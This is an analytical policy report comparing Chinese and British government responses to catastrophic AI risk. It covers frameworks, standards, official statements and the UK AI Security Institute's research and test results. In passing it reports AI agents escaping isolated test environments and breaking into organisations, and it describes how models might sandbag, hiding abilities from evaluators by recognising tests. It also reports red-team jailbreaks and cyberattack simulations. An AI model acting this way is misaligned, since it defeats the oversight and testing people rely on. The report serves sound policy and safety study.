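Sheehan and Singer argue in more detail that the framework reflects serious official concern. They think its main audience is domestic. The regulator's bodies released version 2.0 at China's annual cybersecurity week instead of presenting it to foreign governments at the UN General Assembly the following week, which China used for a different initiative on spreading AI. The drafters included leading laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, which will have to work with any standards that follow. The framework also matches each risk with a technical countermeasure, which would be an odd amount of work for a document meant mainly for show abroad.

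Sheehan and Singer also cite Hong Yanqing, an influential professor at Beijing Institute of Technology who explained version 2.0 to Chinese readers. He considered the discussion of extreme risks one of its most important changes and wrote that it brought existential risks into policy considerations. However, Sheehan and Singer call such explainers an imperfect guide to how officials will carry out the framework.

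Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, an AI safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. This supports the view that the drafters understand loss of control much as their American counterparts do. It is weaker evidence of the party leadership's views, since experts could agree completely while officials in both countries put growth first. According to the same report, carried by Channel NewsAsia, Chinese policymakers treat AI as a powerful technology that the state can govern, while the American debate is about extinction.

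The framework's omissions support the view that it is expert advice without force. It has no penalties, no date by which developers must comply and no level of danger at which release must stop. On catastrophe, it mostly recommends study, monitoring and prevention. Sheehan and Singer also provide evidence for this view. They find that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and that China gives development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

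The framework also has diplomatic uses. ETV Bharat reported that the day after its release, a foreign ministry spokesman responded to a journalist's question about American researchers' warnings by citing version 3.0 in a reply about how seriously China takes AI safety. TC260 publishes an official English translation with the Chinese text. OhmyNews adds that the appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and the right not to be forced to take sides, which are foreign policy positions more than safety measures. These uses don't show that the concern is insincere, because a government can believe a document it also uses for diplomacy.

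I think the regulator and its experts are really concerned about loss of control, because they have returned to the subject three years in a row, updated it with incidents that were only weeks old, and written nine pages on how to manage agents. There is much weaker evidence that China's leaders would accept slower development to reduce the risk, because nothing in the framework requires anyone to slow down. A better test is whether loss of control appears in the standards and rules that Chinese companies have to follow, and whether a regulator has ever held back a model because of it.

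## Chinese rules, standards and official statements on loss of control

Few of the rules that Chinese AI companies must follow deal with AI evading human control. Officials discuss the danger mostly in policies, voluntary guides and speeches, and they often use "loss of control" to mean something as limited as an AI agent exceeding its permissions. Ng's *AI Policy in China* arranges the country's AI policy in layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards, and the main documents fall along that range.

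| Document | Issuer | Legal force | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Cyberspace Administration of China | Binding | Not among the conditions for release |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law (October 2025) | National legislature | Binding, but the AI clause adds no duties | AI risk in general |
| Security requirements for generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025 (April 2025) | TC260 drafted it | Recommended standard | Not a focus; mostly current harms |
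| Emergency-response guide (September 2025) | TC260 | Voluntary | Brief reference to frontier risks |
| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | Internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry | Policy opinion | Agents that misbehave in operation |
| Agent-safety standard (in drafting, September 2026) | National standard | Would be mandatory | Depends on the final text |

### Rules that developers must follow

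The main check on a Chinese chatbot before release comes from the Interim Measures. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that a provider must register its model and pass a security assessment if the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. The provider must show that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly with customers, respects individual rights and is reliable. A model could meet all these conditions and still be able to copy itself to another server. The Measures also cover only public-facing services, so they probably don't apply to a model that a developer runs only on its own machines, as OpenAI's agents were running when they escaped in July.

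GB/T 45654-2025 turns these goals into concrete test criteria. The standard is only recommended, but providers that have to pass the assessment have good reason to follow it. Its 31 risk categories cover content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. An earlier draft of the requirements mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but the drafters later removed the reference. This omission matters more than it would in most Chinese documents because a weapons test in this standard could have become a routine part of releasing a chatbot. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #21* describes the final versions of the country's first national AI security standards as focused on current harms instead of frontier risks.

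Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful about the standard because they think its numerical thresholds show that regulators are willing to set safety standards based on what a model can do. They have a fair point about method, since a regulator that sets pass marks for content could also set one for self-replication, but the thresholds are weak evidence that the regulator wants to do so.

The Cybersecurity Law ranks above all of these documents. In October 2025 legislators added a clause on monitoring and assessing AI risks, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* finds that it contains no new legal requirements. Regulators may still use the clause as a basis for later rules.

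In April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued measures on ethics review that apply earlier in a model's development. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), companies, universities and research institutes must set up committees to review AI projects before they proceed, and certain high-risk projects need a further expert review. A committee could therefore question an experiment on self-improving AI before it began. Whether committees will do so depends partly on supporting standards that two state institutes plan to write.

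A general AI law could create a direct duty to address loss of control. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster progress on AI legislation. But in April 2026, two articles in state media argued against a unified law. Both said a statute would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology, and one said conditions were "not ripe".

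Legal scholars have been drafting model laws. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes proposals from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that would require developers to monitor and assess their models to prevent catastrophic crises caused by loss of control or cascading failures. The proposals are close to what California requires, but the scholars have no power to enact them.

### The May 2026 policy on AI agents

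The three agencies issued their policy on agents on 8 May. According to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), this was the first time China had systematically treated agents as a separate subject of governance.

In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said that agents' high autonomy and broad permissions create risks such as privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and 行为失控, or "behavioural loss of control". The "operational loss of control" in English news reports is probably a translation of the same phrase. The official listed it alongside privacy leaks, which suggests that the agencies were thinking of agents that malfunction or overstep, the mild end of Apollo Research's scale.

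OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments early in 2026. CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or "core production data". The Ministry of State Security then published a guide to using the agent, called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". The title got more than a million views on the social network RedNote.

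The policy's best-known passage is about the ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour. For example, if a factory's agent started deleting production records by mistake, monitoring software would detect the deletions, a supervisor would pause the task, the system would withdraw the agent's access, and staff would restore the records from a backup. These measures would work well against the failure CNCERT described, but much less well against an agent that had already copied itself to someone else's server, because the factory could no longer block it.

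The Chinese text, in a bilingual edition from the newsletter Sinocism, mentions the four abilities in a paragraph on toolchains, the software that people use to build, test and run agents. The agencies call for better tools to spot abnormal behaviour and present the four abilities as the benefit. They don't name anyone who has to have them, so the passage reads more like a research goal than a legal duty. A Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia instead describes the abilities as something the rules require developers to improve. The policy's opening principles are firmer than the toolchain passage and make safety, reliability and trustworthiness "bottom-line requirements" from research through to deployment.

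The policy is also meant to spread the technology. It implements the State Council's "AI Plus" programme, which aims for more than 70% adoption of agents, intelligent devices and similar applications by 2027.

The mandatory standard on agent safety could turn some of this into obligations. Drafting had begun by September 2026, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. It will probably draw on TC260's recent work. In spring 2026 the committee published a 90-page report that identifies 11 threats to agents and proposes eight new standards, though it isn't clear which of these, if any, would be the mandatory one. According to Concordia AI's summary, most of the report covers near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one agent to another. But the report also recommends limits on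 autonomy and mechanisms for people to intervene, which would be useful against a more serious loss of control.

TC260 also set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026, led by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. At its first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The committee's priorities for the year, published four days later, include agent safety, safety guardrails and personal information, but no separate item for frontier risks. Concordia AI has since joined the group, so it now takes part in some of the work it reports on.

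### Using the emergency-response system for AI

Chinese officials have begun to include AI in the country's national system for disasters. Since the early 2000s, the government has prepared for emergencies under a framework called "One Plan, Three Systems", which defines who is responsible for what and lets officials mobilise resources quickly. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs of them, responding, and rebuilding.

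In February 2025 a new National Emergency Response Plan put "artificial intelligence security" on a list of areas for public monitoring and prevention, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases. The list shows that planners expect AI incidents to need a public response. Zhang and colleagues go further and infer that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. That goes a little far, because the list also includes network data security, and most data breaches aren't catastrophic.

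TC260 applied the four phases to generative AI in a practice guide, released as a draft in December 2024 and issued in September 2025. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. The incidents include AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering and hidden backdoors. According to Concordia AI, the guide mentions frontier risks only briefly. It therefore gives companies a procedure for emergencies, but little guidance on recognising a model that is escaping control.

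Zhang and colleagues propose to fill this gap with frontier safety policies. These resemble the frameworks that California requires, in which a developer sets danger thresholds for its models and the safeguards that apply above them. Zhang and colleagues fit the idea into the Chinese phases:

- During prevention, a developer might write that any model able to copy itself to another server without help must stay on isolated machines. Companies would also share information about threats and agree on contacts in government.
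- During monitoring, it tests each model for that ability at set intervals. Computing providers watch their clusters for signs of an AI replicating itself.
- If an incident happens anyway, the developer restricts access to the model and reports to the authorities, and computing providers cut off the hardware it needs to spread.
- Afterwards, staff investigate without assigning blame, update the policy and rehearse similar incidents.

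The policies mainly serve the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare them to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than fire escapes, which limit the losses. They recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make frontier safety policies compulsory. Regulators could add the tests to the security assessment that public services already go through, so they wouldn't need a new approval system.

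Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. That same month, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework that sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross, for risks including loss of control.

However, companies have a poor record of keeping voluntary promises. Three Chinese companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but none has done so, according to Zhang and colleagues. Some Western signatories also broke the promise, and eight of the 20 signatories overall failed to publish. A Concordia AI survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. Zhang and colleagues see such failures as a reason for binding rules, and add that Anthropic weakened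 its policy in February 2026 by dropping a commitment to pause development.

A harder problem is that the proposal, like the testing in TC260's framework, depends on models not hiding their abilities. If a model hid its ability to self-replicate, the developer's scheduled tests might never detect it or trigger the safeguards. The tests would still identify models that show their abilities openly, and monitoring computing clusters might reveal the others.

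### What Chinese leaders and officials have said

Xi Jinping gave his most explicit public warning about loss of control at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the official English version of his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), he called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the Chinese version, he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control (失控). He was therefore asking for safeguards to keep up with the technology, and he didn't suggest slowing it down.

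Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this is Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He had raised it in January, but about future technologies in general. At the Summer Davos meeting in Dalian in June, Premier Li Qiang also warned that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026).

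What Xi meant is less clear. Arcesati points out that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay published in the Communist Party's main theory journal the day before the speech seems to support a broad meaning that includes preserving human judgement and power. But Xi also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, and Arcesati thinks "inherent" could reflect worry about flaws in the models themselves. She finds no clear sign that China's leaders are concerned about alignment as international safety researchers understand it, which is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend.

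Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group puts more weight on where Xi placed safety in his speech. She writes that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches or mention it in passing, but Xi made it the second of his four main points. She connects the change with Chinese models getting closer to the frontier. Xi's first point was openness, including support for open-source AI. Openness and safety are hard to reconcile for the most capable models, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

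The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official summary of the speech, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026), includes the line about keeping AI "always under human control" but omits the sentence on loss of control. The summary is much shorter than the speech, so the omission is probably not a signal, but anyone who relied on the summary would miss the most relevant sentence.

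The cyberspace regulator has been more concrete. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official there, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass test environments, get around safety boundaries and attack real-world systems, according to Channel NewsAsia. This is a much more serious kind of loss of control than the one in the May policy, and it closely matches what OpenAI's agents did in July. An earlier expert commentary on the regulator's website went further, saying that the 2025 framework's principle on loss of control was meant to guard against risks to human survival.

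The foreign ministry had a different emphasis. When American AI leaders called for slower development in September, its spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. The same week, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned about the danger that advanced American models posed to China's critical infrastructure.

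### How high a priority is it?

State media treated the American proposals as self-interested. China Daily called them a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and Global Times described Anthropic's appeal as a "Cold War playbook". Neither charge amounts to denying the risk, and Global Times argued that excluding China would increase the risk of loss of control worldwide. But if officials share the newspapers' suspicion, they are unlikely to accept a slowdown designed by American companies, even if they are worried about the technology.

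The evidence from state research bodies is mixed. A state-affiliated think tank reportedly ranked loss of control from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, as a medium-to-low priority for governance. Its researchers may have thought the danger was remote, or only that other problems needed rules sooner. By contrast, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark in February 2026. However, the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list, and its first results were about agents on personal devices.

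These documents fit well with Tse's view that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. The same dangers appear in Chinese, American and European texts, but Chinese officials put content, data security and the spread of AI through the economy first when they write rules. Agreement among experts may help the two countries talk to each other, but it doesn't place any new obligation on Chinese developers.

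Officials' restrictions on AI are probably better evidence of their priorities than their statements. In 2023 Chinese companies delayed chatbots for months while the regulator finished the Interim Measures, which are mostly about content and fairness. In early 2026 the authorities restricted OpenClaw at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. Both cases show that China can hold back a popular product quickly when officials want to.

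The motive behind China's newest restrictions, its AI export controls, is less clear. The title of an October 2026 brief by Concordia AI describes them as "not the end of open weight". In July, when such controls were still under discussion, Arcesati couldn't tell whether officials were worried about how the models might behave or about Chinese technology leaking abroad.

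## The UK AI Security Institute's priorities, compared with other government institutes

The UK has even fewer binding rules on extreme AI risk than China, but its AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, calls it one of the world's largest and best-funded government efforts on AI's potentially catastrophic risks.

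AISI tests leading models before and after release, tells ministers and allied governments what it finds, and works with developers on fixes. It has no regulatory power.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* links the new name to a focus on serious risks with security implications.

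The US renamed its institute in a similar way four months later. US federal documents came to mention both "safety" and the risk of AI evading human control less often, but the UK continued to address that risk. techUK (2025), a trade association, summarised AISI's research agenda that May under three priorities, including AI alignment and control. The UK's change of name therefore narrowed AISI's work mostly by removing subjects that have little to do with catastrophe.

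### What the institute studies

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six risk domains. The institute chose them partly for their potential to cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security.

- Cyber misuse: how much AI helps attackers, including against critical national infrastructure.
- Dual-use science: models that are very good at scientific tasks and could also help someone misuse that science. The institute's chemical and biological work belongs here, and the agenda gives no details of it.
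- Criminal misuse, such as fraud and impersonation.
- Autonomous systems: AI that takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight, or whose misuse escalates out of control.
- Societal resilience: what happens when people and institutions come to depend on AI, for example in the labour market, in financial markets or in critical infrastructure.
- Human influence: manipulation, persuasion and deception.

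Cyber misuse, dual-use science and autonomous systems are clearly about catastrophic risk. Human influence is the disputed case, as it is in the EU's Code of Practice. Most criminal misuse falls well short of catastrophe. So does much of societal resilience, though a fault in AI embedded in the power grid could be catastrophic. On this reading, half of the domains concern catastrophe, compared with less than a fifth of the entries counted in China's framework. The two documents have different purposes, so the gap reflects AISI's role more than how worried the two governments are.

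The institute's work on autonomous systems deals most directly with the worst outcomes. Its researchers study whether a model could get around the controls on it and, separately, whether it tends to try. They borrow methods from nuclear power and aviation, such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident through everything that had to go wrong first. They then break each dangerous ability into smaller ones and write tests for those, which should let them see a danger developing before any model has the full ability.

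AISI also studies sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides what it can do. The agenda treats this problem as central, and it affects the tests proposed in China too. The agenda describes three ways a model might do it. The model could misbehave so rarely that a short test misses it, wait until it sees evidence that testing is over, or recognise a test and underperform on purpose. AISI is trying several countermeasures, including monitoring a model's written reasoning and checking its internal activity for signs of deception, but none is proven to work.

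According to its website, the AI Security Institute can also mobilise more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers who work on solutions. That is equal to almost a quarter of its annual budget, though "mobilise" may mean that some of the money comes from partners.

### Money and staff

AISI receives £66 million a financial year and has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. The Star reports total government backing of £360 million, enough for about five and a half years at that rate. It also reports a workforce of roughly 100, which is probably a little low, since AISI counts more than 100 technical staff and has policy and operations teams too.

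Hiring is hard even with this budget. Staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies.

In October 2026 the government announced a package of AI funding, described in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, reports that it included £120 million for the institute and £165 million for biosecurity. If all £120 million is additional, spreading it over three years would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60%, while spending it in one year would nearly triple that year's budget.

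10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says the Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Not all of this is spending on catastrophic risk, because protecting a council's computers from ransomware is mostly ordinary cybersecurity. If the £500 million includes the institute's £120 million, the institute's share is 24%.

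### The institute's published work by risk

AISI's best-known publications of 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of where its public effort goes. The count below covers seven studies, benchmarks and test reports that the institute featured or that press and legal commentary discussed. Each counts once, under the main risk it measures. The count excludes plans, letters and reports that cover several risks.

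| Main risk | Count | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 3 | Test of Anthropic's Mythos; comparison of open and closed models; Zero Energy test |
| Loss of control | 2 | Self-replication benchmark; research on models that "cheat" |
| Human influence | 1 | Persuasion study in *Science* |
| Malicious use of agents in general | 1 | AgentHarm benchmark |
| Chemical and biological misuse | 0 | |
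| Societal resilience | 0 | |

Seven publications are too few for percentages, and the selection favours work that makes news. Cyber's lead is still believable, because two of the three cyber publications appeared in the institute's biggest announcements of 2026.

The zero for chemical and biological misuse is misleading. This is one of the risks AISI takes most seriously, but it withholds the details of that work because a good account of how a model helps with a pathogen would also help a terrorist. The Star's reporter watched four AISI experts trick a chatbot into giving instructions for a biological weapon.

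Some of the institute's published work is also relevant to more than one risk, such as its research on "cheating", in which models pursue a task beyond its original scope or break rules they were given. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the institute's findings suggest that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging, particularly in cybersecurity.

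### What the tests found

The institute's most striking recent result is about cyberattacks. In April 2026 Mythos became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. According to The Star, an attack of this kind has 32 steps and takes a skilled person about 20 hours. AISI then built harder simulations. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which it published on 1 December, gives the results of the hardest one.

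Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has much stronger security than the earlier network, and its designers didn't deliberately add a way to break in. Each model had no login details and a single objective, to gain administrative control of the research section. The success counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

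| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Twelve runs are a small sample, and 12 successes are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with any true success rate above about 78%. The difference from the older model is still far too large to be luck.

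The test makes real attacks look easier than they are because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the researchers intended. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the result a significant step up but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The result is still worrying for catastrophic risk, mainly because almost anyone can afford the $168 price, while few groups can afford a team of expert hackers for weeks.

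AISI also tracks how quickly models improve. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it estimated that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Task length grows about 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and about 5.3-fold if it doubles every five.

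The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises the Trends Report's mixed finding on weapons. The best systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do. Making a weapon takes more than completing a general laboratory procedure, but a lack of practical skill is one of the things that has kept novices from making one.

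Safeguards improved over the same period. The institute's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, looked for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting around a model's safety rules. Finding one took minutes on one generation of models and several hours on a later one, about 40 times as long. However, the team got past the safeguards of every system it tested. Several hours of expert work is a real obstacle for a casual user, but probably not for a determined group with the right skills.

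These improvements also don't help much with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Anyone who downloads such a model can train the refusals out of it. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A dangerous ability that first appears behind a company's safeguards may therefore be freely available within about half a year.

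The results on loss of control were more reassuring at first. The institute's self-replication benchmark has 50 tasks, each testing an ability a model would need to copy itself across the internet. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that by the end of 2025 the institute had seen early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and no model had shown harmful behaviour spontaneously. Eight months later, Kimi K3 got around the institute's isolated test environment. By then, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations during tests.

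At the end of November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, put the risk much more bluntly in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (AI Security Institute, 2026). They wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but stressed that they remained "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as saying there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. This is probably the starkest official statement on loss of control from any of the four governments in 2026, given that it came from staff who run the tests.

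### Access that the UK cannot compel

Nearly all of this testing depends on American companies agreeing to it. The institute has voluntary agreements with major developers that give it access to models before release, and these have sometimes worked well. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the US to get access to Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

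*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access returned after 17 days. It is uncertain how much access the institute lost in the meantime, because ministers never confirmed a general loss, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. But AISI wrote in September that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

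On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Zero Energy report in December suggests that cooperation with OpenAI had recovered too, since the institute would almost certainly have needed the company's help to test its models with their safeguards off. But Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

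Accounts differ on how much access the institute gets, even when companies cooperate. The institute says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The Star reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies discuss their methods in general terms but keep the details of training secret. Those details would be particularly useful for detecting sandbagging, because a developer may know that its model has seen similar tests before.

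A law could make access compulsory, but people disagree on whether the institute should enforce it. A 2024 Tony Blair Institute report, summarised in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*, advised the government to make AISI an independent scientific body and resist calls to turn it into a regulator. Companies may well be more open with researchers who cannot fine them. A Labour contributor to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argued instead that the institute's expertise makes it the natural regulator for the most powerful systems. The September episode strengthens the case for making it a regulator, but only partly, because a developer required by British law to submit a model before selling it in the UK might release it elsewhere first.

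Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making the institute less dependent on early access to models by having it help build a British industry of AI evaluators and research ways to verify what AI developers and agents are doing. The institute's free testing software, Inspect, already has users at several other national institutes, including the American one. This work would preserve some British influence if access failed again, but it couldn't replace testing the newest models before release.

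### What UK policy texts say

The governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 dealt mainly with growth and adoption. No bill to introduce the promised regulation had appeared by December 2025, and the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill.

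In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill, citing the "scale and seriousness" of the threats to human rights, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports. Human rights cover more than catastrophic risk, so a law that followed the committee's advice might deal mostly with discrimination and privacy.

The same month, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill, the parliamentary text closest to the subject. The bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. This is effectively a legal definition of severe loss of control, stricter than anything in the EU's AI Act. Such bills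 rarely become law, and this one had no government backing when the House of Commons scheduled its second reading for 13 November.

Ministers have preferred to amend a cybersecurity bill. In his October speech, Narayan promised to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The amendments would cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said the plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. She added that even the reporting duty might fall only on the victims, such as hospitals and water companies.

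Her doubts look justified so far. Downing Street described the bill again in early December and mentioned one amendment, which commits the government to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services. The bill would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. This rule would help after an AI agent attacked a hospital, but it wouldn't oblige the developer to test the agent for such behaviour.

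Ministers' statements have changed much faster than the law. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and that humans must always retain control over AI. He cited the institute's letter and a suspected AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. He set up a cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when the UK leads the G20 in 2027. Judged by speeches, British attention to catastrophic risk would have rated moderate in the summer and very high by December, but it would still rate near zero judged by statutes, as developers had no new duties.

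### The American, European and Chinese counterparts

The UK institute has counterparts in the US, the EU and China, but they do quite different jobs.

| Body | What it is | Size | Access to models | Catastrophic-risk work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Research body in a ministry | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff | Voluntary agreements | Weapons, cyber, loss of control; chemical and biological details not public |
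| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Testing centre in the Commerce Department | About $10 million in 2026 | Voluntary | Tests for national security risks |
| EU AI Office | Regulator within the European Commission | 40 of 140 staff on AI safety | Can require it by law | Checks how companies assess systemic risk |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Network of institutions | At least eight founding members | Unclear at launch | Mainly international dialogue at launch |

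The funding figures for the UK and US come from AISI and The Star. At The Star's exchange rate, the UK institute's £66 million is about $88 million, almost nine times what the American centre receives, although the US has a much larger economy and nearly all the leading developers. The comparison is a little unfair to the US because the centre's budget wouldn't include the classified cyber testing that other agencies do under the June 2026 order. The centre is also in the same country as those developers, and American officials evidently have some influence over who else gets early access to a model.

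The EU AI Office has fewer than half as many safety staff as AISI has technical staff, judging by Agence Europe's count. Its staff also have to supervise companies, read their reports and prepare legal cases, which leaves less time for original research. But the Commission can demand a model's weights and fine a company that refuses, while AISI can only ask for them. The AI Office would therefore be better placed to obtain a dangerous test result that a developer was hiding, though AISI could probably teach more to an honest developer that had missed a danger.

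China's association is the hardest to assess. A group of leading Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, announced it at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and described it as China's counterpart to the other countries' institutes. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) found that the association claimed government backing but that no government representative had yet publicly endorsed it. Concordia AI also considered the association's domestic mandate and ability to test models open questions. The Star lists China among the countries with institutes similar to Britain's, but on this evidence that overstates the association's status at its launch.

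Catastrophic risk did come up around the launch, when Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, connected the association with concern about "future AI risks" as well as problems with present applications. Some of its members do relevant work under their own names. Shanghai AI Lab published risk thresholds with Concordia AI, and CAICT planned deception tests for its benchmark. A fair estimate of China's resources would have to add up what these institutions spend on such work, because counting only the association's spending would miss most of it.

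### Does testing count as much as law?

Measured by money and staff, the UK would rank above the US and probably above the EU in its attention to catastrophic risk, but it would rank last of the four on binding duties. Sceptics can reasonably say that only the ranking on binding duties matters, since a government that finds a dangerous model and cannot stop its release has not made anyone safer. Narayan told developers in October that they should not release a system if they can't adequately control the risks, but no British law obliges them to follow that advice.

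That underrates what testing has already done. Companies fix weaknesses that the institute reports to them, and Burnham based his warning on the institute's letter. Without its own experts, the British government would have had to rely on the developers' accounts of how dangerous their models were. A duty to assess catastrophic risk is also hard to enforce if nobody in government can tell a good assessment from a bad one. This is a worry for the state agencies in California and New York that will receive reports.

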